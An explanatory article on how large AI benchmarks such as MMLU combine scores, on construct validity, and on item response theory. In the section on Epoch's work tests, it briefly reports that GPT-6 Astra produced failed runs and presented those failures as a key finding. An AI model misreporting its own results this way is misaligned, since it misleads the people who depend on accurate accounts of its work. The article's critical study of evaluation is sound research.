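# Coverage and interpretability in very large AI benchmarks

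## How a large benchmark turns many answers into one score

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same collection to different models and compare the results. Early benchmarks mostly tested a single skill. Many of the best-known ones today pool thousands of questions from dozens of fields, and developers usually report the result as one percentage. This makes models easy to rank, but it leaves unclear what the percentage measures.

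The running example here is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) to test how much knowledge language models learn from their training text. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%.

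An item is one question or problem in a benchmark, with its rule for scoring an answer. For a multiple-choice item, the rule is to compare the answer with the answer key, the list of answers counted as correct. People compile the key, so it may contain mistakes. A task is a group of items of one kind. In MMLU, the tasks are the 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. A suite is a benchmark made of several tasks or several earlier benchmarks.

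When several models have answered all the items, the results form a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, usually with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used a matrix of about 14 million entries, which recorded how 1,000 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) answered the 14,042 items of the MMLU test set. The aggregate score is a single number computed from a whole row. A model with 80% on MMLU has roughly 11,200 ones in its row, but the percentage doesn't show which items they belong to. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each test taker's ability and each item's properties together, therefore starts from the matrix.

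Coverage is the extent to which a benchmark's items sample the full range of what it is meant to test. The textbook chapter *Validity*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a benchmark labeled "reasoning" that contains only arithmetic word problems. Its coverage is poor however many problems it includes, because it leaves out logical, causal, analogical and spatial reasoning. The interpretability of a score is how well one can say what produced it and what follows from it. (Interpretability also means the study of a model's internal workings, which is a different subject.) Good coverage and an interpretable score both bear on construct validity, but they do not establish it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about a property that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or safety.

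### Averaging over items and averaging over subjects

MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size. The *MMLU* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation software package, lists 1,534 items for professional law, 895 for moral scenarios and exactly 100 for each of ten other subjects. Paquin and Jain count 3,153 items in the 19 subjects that MMLU's designers classify as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and 10,889 items in the other 38 subjects.

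There are two obvious ways to turn 57 subject results into one. Let n₁ to n₅₇ be the numbers of items in the subjects and a₁ to a₅₇ a model's accuracy in each. Then:

item average = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + n₅₇a₅₇) / 14,042

subject average = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₅₇) / 57

The item average, which machine-learning papers call the micro-average, is the fraction of all questions answered correctly, so each subject's weight equals its share of the questions. The subject average, or macro-average, gives each of MMLU's 57 subjects a weight of 1/57, whatever its size. The weights for MMLU are as follows.

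| Part of MMLU | Items | Weight in the item average | Weight in the subject average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| College chemistry | 100 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| All 19 STEM subjects | 3,153 | 22.5% | 33.3% |
| All 38 other subjects | 10,889 | 77.5% | 66.7% |

In the item average, professional law has more weight than the ten smallest subjects combined. A model that improves by ten points in every STEM subject gains 2.2 points in the item average and 3.3 in the subject average.

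Suppose a test has 800 items that require only recalling a fact and 200 that require several steps of reasoning. Model A gets 90% of the recall items and 40% of the multi-step items right, while Model B gets 80% of each. When every item counts equally, both models score 80%, because A has 720 + 80 = 800 right answers and B has 640 + 160 = 800. If the two parts count equally instead, A scores 65% and B still scores 80%.

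The models tie at 80% only because of how many items of each kind the benchmark contains. If the builders had collected 900 recall items and 100 multi-step ones, A would have led by 85% to 80%. A leads when recall carries more than four fifths of the weight and trails when it carries less. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes a claim about what matters, even if they simply counted right answers and never thought about weights. Someone who wants a model for looking up facts may well be right to prefer A.

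Weighting tasks equally is also a claim about how much each one matters. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) said they weighted the eight language tasks in *SuperGLUE* equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for anything else. When tasks differ in size, equal task weights also give individual items very unequal weights. In MMLU's subject average, one college chemistry question counts as much as fifteen professional law questions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) averages over groups of items so that the largest cannot dominate, but notes that a tiny group can then move the result more than its number of examples would suggest.

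The score also depends on what counts as one task. MMLU tests psychology at both high-school and professional level, so the subject gets two of the 57 shares of the score. Professional law gets only one, although it has more items than the two psychology tasks combined. This weighting need not be deliberate. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes a similar case in HELM, a large suite from Stanford University, where several datasets form a single unit because an earlier benchmark had bundled them.

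Both averages have been reported as MMLU scores. *Groups & Benchmarks*, documentation for the widely used testing program LM Evaluation Harness, describes the MMLU score as an average over items. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on the platform Hugging Face, averaged over tasks instead. In a Hugging Face forum thread, thomwolf's *MMLU blog post discussion*, a user pointed out that the original MMLU code weights by items and asked which method the leaderboard used. A staff member replied that the score was "just a simple average" of the accuracies on individual tasks.

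The choice of weights often makes little difference in practice. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, on MMLU, it scored 43.9% in the weighted average. Equal weights for the four broad disciplines (humanities, social science, STEM and other) would have given 44.2%. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks for models of genetic sequences, ranked 40 models by their average over all tasks and by their average over 13 categories. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean the same order. A likely reason for such agreement, at least on MMLU, is that models good at one subject tend to be good at the others. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, found a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects across 4,272 models.

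A correlation near 1 is reassuring about the broad order of a long list, but less so for anyone choosing between two particular models, because neighbours can still swap places. In *GENEB*, the weighting mattered most for models built for something other than the domain under test. The invented models A and B are an extreme pair, but a buyer who needs multi-step reasoning has to know whether the shortlist contains a similar pair.

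### Why benchmarks grew

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) traces how benchmarks grew from individual datasets, such as the 2016 reading-comprehension test SQuAD, to small collections and then to very large ones. The motive was reasonable, because a system could do well on one dataset and fail on slightly different text, which a single-task test could not reveal.

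In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing English tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether one statement follows from another. They hoped that doing well on all nine would require knowledge that a model could carry from task to task. The overall score was an average over tasks. It is hard to see what else it could have been, because the test sets ranged from 146 items to about 391,000. In an average over items, about 92% of the score would have come from the largest task, which was judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

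But equal weighting also meant that a task with only 146 items, which requires a system to work out what a pronoun refers to, made up a ninth of the GLUE score. Wang and colleagues report in the *SuperGLUE* paper that the task was so hard that many teams gave up on it and submitted the more common of the two answers for every item. For those systems, a ninth of the total did not measure language understanding.

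GLUE stopped being a hard test after little more than a year. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 points against an estimated 87.1 for humans, yet it beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. *SuperGLUE* replaced it with harder tasks and the same kind of total score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded a Microsoft model at 90.3 on SuperGLUE against a human average of 89.8, but added that this did not mean machines had surpassed people on every task in the suite.

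MMLU was a response to this quick turnover. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the existing tests missed something, since models that plainly did not understand language as people do were getting near-human scores on them. They covered a much wider range of subjects at several levels of difficulty, which they thought ideal for finding a model's blind spots. The benchmark did expose some in GPT-3, which got 69% in US foreign policy but 26%, about the level of guessing, in college chemistry. These differences are visible in the 57 separate subject results but can't be worked out from the overall score of 43.9%.

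HELM took breadth further. Liang and colleagues began with a taxonomy of the uses and qualities they would have liked to test, chose a subset they could afford, and published a list of what was missing. They ran 30 models on 42 scenarios (a scenario is roughly a task), and for 16 core scenarios they measured calibration, robustness, bias and other qualities alongside accuracy. Even without a total score, HELM made models easier to compare. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common, so nobody could compare them. HELM raised the average to 96%.

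Neither suite is at the frontier now. HELM stopped adding evaluations to its official leaderboards in June 2026, according to *HELM Benchmark* on systems-analysis.ru. The best MMLU result on LMMarketCap's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding Leaderboard* is 94%, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. Newer suites have harder items but still have to combine their scores. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Arrow* that the plain mean remains the usual way to do this, though a growing literature proposes other rules for ranking models.

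### What breadth buys and what it costs

Each added task widens the range of abilities that the benchmark samples, which gives a better basis for general statements about a model. It also lowers the weight of every existing task and adds another unknown score to the total. With two tasks and known weights, a reader can calculate one task's score from the total and the other task's score. With 57 subjects, the reader would need the total and 56 subject scores to calculate the remaining one.

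An overall score can hide a model's collapse in a small subject. Suppose a model gets 80% in every MMLU subject, and a later version drops to guessing level in college chemistry but is otherwise unchanged. The item average falls by 0.4 points and the subject average by about 1. Few people would notice either. The same collapse in professional law, a much larger subject, would lower the item average by 6 points and the subject average by about 1. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) illustrates the problem with 15 real models and two subjects, abstract algebra and high school macroeconomics. The models' order by average accuracy across the two subjects was a poor guide to their order in either one.

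This loss comes from averaging the results into a single number. Adding items to a benchmark removes no information, because the response matrix of a broad benchmark contains the whole matrix of any narrower benchmark inside it. Other problems are harder to avoid. With two or more tasks, someone has to choose the weights, and someone also has to pay for the models' answers. The original HELM study used more than 17 million queries.

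Much of the confusion around large benchmarks comes from careless construction or use, which would do just as much harm in a test of one subject. Examples include wrong entries in an answer key and undisclosed differences in procedure. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* found that two sets of MMLU results for Meta's LLaMA models differed because different evaluation code had been run on the same questions. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) re-ran MMLU on 25 models with prompts as uniform as they could make them. Their results differed from the developers' figures by up to 5 points, more than ten times the effect of the imaginary collapse in chemistry on the item average. They also cite a Google post that compared a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, obtained with a special prompting method, with a GPT-4 score obtained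 with the ordinary method. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary method.

Even the list of subjects has varied. HELM Lite, a smaller version of the suite, showed an MMLU score from five subjects, which together contain under 4% of the benchmark's items. A short version may be sensible, but a reader who sees "MMLU" on both leaderboards has no reason to suspect that the scores come from different tests.

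Adding more items does not fix this kind of problem. In one of the Stanford AIMS Lab's examples, a model tends to choose the first option. That tendency distorts the thousandth answer as much as the tenth, so the average converges on the wrong value.

MMLU's subjects vary in size, apparently because more questions were available for some than for others. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that some subjects lacked thousands of freely available questions, while law had plenty. Any builder who wants 57 subjects will run into such shortages, but they don't have to determine how much each subject counts toward the score. A builder can collect whatever questions exist and still state each subject's weight in advance.

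## Whether a score supports the claim made from it

If a benchmark's weights were stated in advance and its answer key has no mistakes, a model's score, such as 80% on MMLU, accurately measures how it did on the test's questions. Few people quote the score for that purpose. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that chief executives recite their MMLU results to shareholders. The shareholders presumably take the results as evidence of how capable the model is. That conclusion needs separate evidence, which more questions of the same kind would not provide.

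### The idea of construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They could not check a personality test against personality directly, because nobody can observe personality. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing the theory around a construct such as personality instead. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of lawful relationships that connect it to other constructs and to observations. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check whether they come true.

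Someone who believes in a general "reasoning ability" might predict that models with more of it will do better on two differently worded reasoning tests and finish more multi-step work, while scores on a quiz of memorized facts will follow it less closely. Results that match these predictions support both the test and the theory. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since the test may be poor or there may be no such single ability. Even matching results leave room for doubt because, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, quite different networks of relationships between abilities and scores can produce the same data. The lab imagines a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. Its scores are stable and internally consistent, but the best models are those that trained on the site and remember the solutions.

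In 1995, Samuel Messick treated validity as the single question of how well evidence and theory support what people take a score to mean. He held that no test is valid in itself, so a set of schoolbook problems may support a claim about school mathematics but not one about logic. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of the evidence, which remains controversial. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a safety benchmark that becomes a standard proof of regulatory compliance. Developers learn to do well on its items and neglect other dangers, so a high score is no longer good evidence of safety.

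Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the idea into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score writes down every inference between the raw answers and the decision, then looks for evidence for each one, especially where the argument seems weakest. These inferences usually go from the answers to a score, from the score to performance on similar items, then to performance outside the test, and finally to a decision.

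### From phenomenon to claim in GSM8K

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct), a task and a metric, which together support a claim. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, is a simple example. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to give short answers to word problems, and its metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the one in the key. The claim is whatever someone then concludes about a model from its score.

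If a model scores 90%, people could draw at least four conclusions, each of which needs an assumption that the previous one did not.

| Claim | Added assumption | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved 90% of the GSM8K problems | Exact match recognizes correct solutions | Read a sample of the marked answers |
| It would solve about 90% of new problems like these | It did not see the problems or their answers in training | Write new problems and compare the scores |
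| It is good at mathematical reasoning | Its successes and failures come from reasoning, not from reading or arithmetic | Reword the problems, supply a calculator, try other mathematics |
| It would make a good tutor | Models that solve problems well also explain them well | Try it with pupils |

A score may not fully support even the claim in the top row. A model that reasons correctly but gets the last addition wrong receives no credit, while one whose two errors cancel out receives full credit. Scoring rules for more complicated tasks can produce worse errors. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

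For the second row, there is direct evidence against some models. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance dropped significantly on new problems similar to GSM8K's. They think the likely reason is contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the test items or close variants of them.

The GSM8K paper describes a difficulty with the third claim. It attributes the hardness of the problems to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and it reports giving the model a calculator so that arithmetic would not get in the way. A laboratory that leaves out the calculator may get a lower score from a model that reasons equally well. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 3 × 14 + 2, which the scoring program then evaluates. They also recommend rating how much reading and how much logic each problem requires.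 They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that a reader needs more explanation before taking it as a measure of logical reasoning. That seems right, and it is a fairly good result for a benchmark. The fourth claim is about teaching, which GSM8K does not test.

### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists call good coverage of a construct "content validity". Adding items improves it only if they fill gaps. Caban reports an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by a list of model capabilities based on the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A regulator would learn nothing about these dangers from more questions of the existing kinds.

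Experts judge content validity by comparing the definition of the construct with the items and looking for gaps. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, AI builders often skip this step and start from whatever data they already have.

A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of something else. The lab suggests checking this with two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, which consists of competition problems. If both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. If mathematical reasoning differs from everyday common sense, GSM8K should correlate more with MATH than with tests of common sense.

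For language models, the discriminant requirement is harder to satisfy than the convergent one. Xie and colleagues found that even very different MMLU subjects typically correlate at about 0.9, so the same correlation between GSM8K and MATH would be little evidence that they measure mathematical ability in particular. It would be informative only if their correlations with other subjects were clearly lower.

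Criterion validity is the agreement between a score and an outside standard. Researchers call it concurrent validity when the standard is available at the same time as the score. One possible standard is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. If a benchmark's scores follow the Arena's ratings, that is some evidence that the benchmark is valid, provided that the votes are a good measure of quality. But voters may well prefer a confident answer to a correct one. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the underlying problem as circular, since anyone with a perfect measure of reasoning would not need the benchmark.

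Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later outcomes, such as whether programmers who work with a high-scoring coding assistant find it useful over the following months. Bean and colleagues describe how a benchmark built from a human exam can lack it. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME results would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. The questions suit the people they were written for, who have different weaknesses.

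### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark builders provide such evidence. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then removed papers that plainly did not fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each remaining paper's phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

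Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions (about 37% of all the benchmarks) to be contested, because the term has many competing definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon combined several abilities. For example, a benchmark of "agentic capabilities" requires a model to recognize what the user wants and produce output in a required structure.

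Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Builders often chose items because they were easy to obtain, with 12.3% relying entirely on such convenience samples and another 27.0% relying on them in part. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, but a paper could qualify just by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers made more specific comparisons, such as with other benchmarks on similar phenomena (35.2%) or with a human baseline (32.4%).

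These percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply. The team reviewed 46 papers twice, and the average agreement across 30 questions was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa. This statistic is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by picking answers at random, and 1 when they always agree. On a yes/no question, a kappa of 0.524 means that reviewers give the same answer about 76% of the time. Reviewers presumably agreed more often about whether a paper contained a statistical test than about whether a definition was contested, so the 16.0% is probably more reliable than the 47.8%.

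The review also cannot establish how many of the benchmarks are valid, because Bean and colleagues coded what papers reported. A good benchmark may come with a careless paper, and a paper's argument that its benchmark is valid may be wrong. Bean and colleagues did not test whether better-documented benchmarks predict real performance better, which would be the most useful thing to know about their recommendations. They also counted every paper once, however many people use its benchmark.

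The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some that developers cite most when they announce a model. It also left out papers that merely repackaged or slightly altered earlier benchmarks, and some suites fit that description. The finding that validity evidence is often thin may also hold for large suites, but the 445 papers are not a sample of them.

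### Constructs that cause answers and indices defined by their parts

The high proportion of composites raises the question of validity, which is easy to overlook when a score is called a "measure". Stanford AIMS Lab adopts the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's definition, under which an instrument is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the liquid rise. A reasoning test would meet it if models got more items right because they reasoned better.

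A consumer price index works the other way round. Statisticians choose a basket of goods and average the changes in their prices. The index goes up because prices such as rents have gone up. The index is defined by its parts and weights, so there need not be any single quantity behind the prices for it to measure.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a well-known summary score for language models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists its nine evaluations in four groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The name suggests that the index measures an underlying quality called intelligence, but the score can be calculated whether or not such a quality exists.

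The checks needed before adding a task to a suite depend on whether the suite measures a causal construct or a defined index. Suppose a suite contains nine tasks in answering customers' questions, and its builders consider adding one in which the model must refuse to reveal another customer's data. They find that models good at the nine are no better than others at the tenth. If the suite is meant to measure reasoning, this is a reason to leave the new task out, because success on it seems to have a different cause. If the suite is an index of readiness for customer service, the task belongs in it, because a company needs both skills and results on the nine tasks can't substitute for results on the tenth.

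For a causal construct, new tasks should correlate with the old ones, and adding them should mostly make the estimate more precise. AI researchers can go beyond correlations because they can change how a model is trained, while psychologists can't control a person's childhood in the same way. If researchers train a model to reason better and its scores improve only on items that resemble the new training data, memorization is a more likely explanation than better reasoning.

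Anyone who builds a defined index has to show that its parts and weights suit its purpose. They also have to track versions, since adding or removing a part changes the definition. Artificial Analysis lists 14 evaluations as "legacy", including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A total that included these older evaluations would be a value of a different index from a total computed from the present nine evaluations, even if both indices had the same name.

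Problems arise when people build an index and then treat it as a construct. MMLU had a good reason to combine law and chemistry, which was to search for blind spots, but its average doesn't necessarily measure one thing. The strong correlations between the subjects would fit a common cause, but that cause could be the amount of training text. Determining whether a suite's items share one ability requires statistical analysis. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a composite separately, though they allow that combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate.

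### The argument against "general" benchmarks

The best-known criticism of broad benchmarks, by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), objects to calling them "general". In an argument retold in the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *AI off the Rails*, they compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book about Grover, the Sesame Street puppet. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms follow arbitrary categories, and everything else is covered by a door that leads outside.

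A benchmark consists of particular data and a particular metric, which somebody chose, often without examining the categories behind them. Raji and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can include everything that would make it general. When researchers present a high score as progress toward "general-purpose capabilities", they claim more than the items can support. Adding tasks increases a benchmark's coverage, but what it leaves out has no obvious limit, so the objection applies to a suite of a thousand tasks as it does to a suite of nine.

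This objection is close to decisive against an index, because nobody can finish a list of everything, and a "general" index covers only what its builders included. General benchmarks could be defended on the grounds that general ability is a causal construct, so a sample of tasks is enough to measure it, just as a doctor can take a patient's temperature without measuring every part of the body. This defence has some force, but it works only if such an ability exists and the tasks sample its effects fairly. Calling a benchmark "general" is no evidence for either assumption, and Raji and colleagues give reason to doubt the second.

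### The case for rankings

Hardt grants many complaints about benchmarks, including that they reward gaming and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. "All of this is true," Hardt writes in the essay, but Hardt wants to explain why benchmarks still drove progress for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview, introduces Hardt with the view that benchmarks were "the mistake that made machine learning". The book that the essay announced, Hardt (2025), *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, addresses the same question throughout.

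In the essay, Hardt argues that benchmarks mainly provide rankings of models. Absolute scores transfer poorly even between similar datasets, but the order of the models stays surprisingly consistent. The evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the important network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

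This defense replaces the claim that a score of 90% means the model can reason with the weaker claim that the higher-scoring of two models is better. The weaker claim is often enough for research. A researcher choosing between two network designs, for example, doesn't need to know what an accuracy of 76% means in itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the custom that a new method is accepted largely because it beats the best existing result.

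Hardt says it is less clear that the defense covers language models. Every design in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same data, but language models have trained on different, mostly undisclosed text, so a weaker model may be better prepared for the test than a stronger one. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, which outsiders can do only if the developer lets them train the model. Hardt also concludes that the earlier stability of rankings does not hold for suites of many tasks, because adding even weak models can change the order at the top. The evidence for stable rankings is therefore strongest for single-task benchmarks in image recognition, whereas Raji and colleagues object above all to benchmarks that people call general.

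### Two models that tie on an index

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has compared a benchmark index with a sample of its own work. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. In the work sample's first round in October, six models received 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, data-center research and study planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the score is the share of an employee's grading criteria that the output meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

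Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index. On Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

The mismatch was reversed in October, when GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index but both models averaged 65% on the tasks. The two models also had opposite strengths, as Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

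All this fits the case against "general" benchmarks, because a tie on a broad index did not mean equal usefulness to one employer. But Epoch's tasks are also specific. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they found it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most. Treating Epoch's ranking as the ranking for "real work" repeats the mistake that Raji and colleagues described, although with more realistic tasks.

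The result is awkward for Hardt's view but does not refute it. The two models were tied on the index, so the tasks separated them without reversing a ranking. Larger differences did carry over to the tasks. In October the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, and the best of them was 11 points behind the leaders on Epoch's index for cybersecurity.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not have answered Epoch's question, because an employer who wants to hand over a job needs to know whether the work is good enough, and the best of six models may still fall short. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues count a 65% result as a failed task, since a person still has to find and correct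 the mistakes.

Epoch's average also needs careful reading. The group removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Dropping tasks once models can do them will make the average understate how much of Epoch's work they can take over. The test is also small. In October it had 11 equally weighted tasks, so one model would lead another by 18 points if it met every criterion on two tasks where the other met none, and they scored the same on the rest.

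## Estimating what each item contributes

MMLU weights all items equally, so each right answer adds 1/14,042 to the total. But an item that every model gets right raises all their scores by the same amount, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice items. On 1,685 of them, or 8%, every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the right one.

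Item response theory (IRT) uses the response matrix to estimate how much each item helps distinguish the models that answer it. Psychologists developed IRT for human exams. Researchers in language processing began to use it in place of accuracy in 2016, according to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026).

### From one parameter to four

The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model. Each language model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The probability P of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

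P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. P is 50% if a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% if the ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

The odds of a right answer, P/(1 − P), equal e^(θ − b). If two models answer the same item, the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities, because b cancels out. A model that is one unit stronger has about 2.7 times the odds on every item. If the Rasch model fits the data, we can therefore compare two models that answered different items, as long as we know how difficult those items are.

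The two-parameter model adds the discrimination a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

A higher discrimination (a) makes the curve steeper around the item's difficulty (b). If one model is half a unit below an item's difficulty and another is half a unit above it, their chances of a right answer are 27% and 73% when a = 2. When a = 0.5, they are 44% and 56%, so the answers hardly separate the two models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a logic item with a discrimination of about 2.45, for which the chances would be 23% and 77%.

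This flexibility means that which of two items is harder can depend on the model being tested. Suppose item X has a = 2 and b = 0, and item Y has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. A weak model with θ = −2 has a 2% chance on X and a 22% chance on Y, while a strong model with θ = 2 has a 98% chance on X and a 68% chance on Y. X is therefore harder than Y for the weak model but easier for the strong one. Some measurement theorists avoid this by treating the Rasch model as a standard that good items should meet, and would rather drop items that don't fit than change the equation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, points out that AI researchers can check whether the order of items stays the same, since they can put the same question to a model many times and count the right answers. Examiners can't do that with people, because people remember the question.

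In both versions, a very weak model has almost no chance of a right answer. On a four-option question, it would still get about a quarter right by guessing. The three-parameter model adds a lower limit c for this. The four-parameter model also adds an upper limit d, for items that even very strong models sometimes miss:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

| Version | What it estimates for each item | P when θ = b |
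|---|---|---|
| One parameter | b | 50% |
| Two parameters | a, b | 50% |
| Three parameters | a, b, c | 62.5% if c = 0.25 |
| Four parameters | a, b, c, d | 57.5% if c = 0.25 and d = 0.9 |

Land and Bikel note that the lower limit can fall below the guessing rate when a wrong option is attractive enough to draw models away from the right one. The upper limit, d, allows for careless slips, but a very low d can also mean that the answer key is wrong, and Land and Bikel use it to find such errors.

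### Fitting the curves to a response matrix

The response matrix contains only ones and zeros, so both the abilities and the item properties have to be estimated from it. For the matrix of 1,000 models and 14,042 MMLU items, the two-parameter version has 1,000 abilities, 14,042 difficulties and 14,042 discriminations, or 29,084 unknowns in all. The matrix provides about 14 million answers for estimating them.

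Fitting means looking for the model abilities and item curves that make the observed matrix most probable. For any choice of these, the equation gives each cell a probability P of a right answer. A right answer contributes P, a wrong one contributes 1 − P, and the product over all cells is the likelihood of the matrix. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, maximize this likelihood by alternating between two steps. They hold the abilities fixed and find the best curve for each item, then hold the curves fixed and find the best ability for each model. They repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

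Many sets of numbers fit equally well. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so every probability stays the same. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore have to anchor the scale, usually by setting the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model in that set of models.

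The anchor limits which comparisons of ability are valid. Stanford AIMS Lab compares ability to temperature in degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention, so a model with θ = 2 isn't twice as able as one with θ = 1. If a hundred weak models are added and the scale is anchored again, a previously average model gets an ability above 0, although the model hasn't changed. Takayama and Shimizu anchor each MMLU subject separately, so an ability of 1.0 in psychology isn't comparable to 1.0 in algebra, even for the same model.

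*Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* explains that estimating abilities and items together biases the item estimates, discrimination most of all, because every additional model adds another unknown ability. The bias shrinks as tests get longer, so it should matter less for a benchmark with 12,000 items than for a school exam with 40. Briggs's *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM* describes a common alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities instead of estimating each one. This removes the bias but makes the result depend on the assumed distribution, typically a bell curve.

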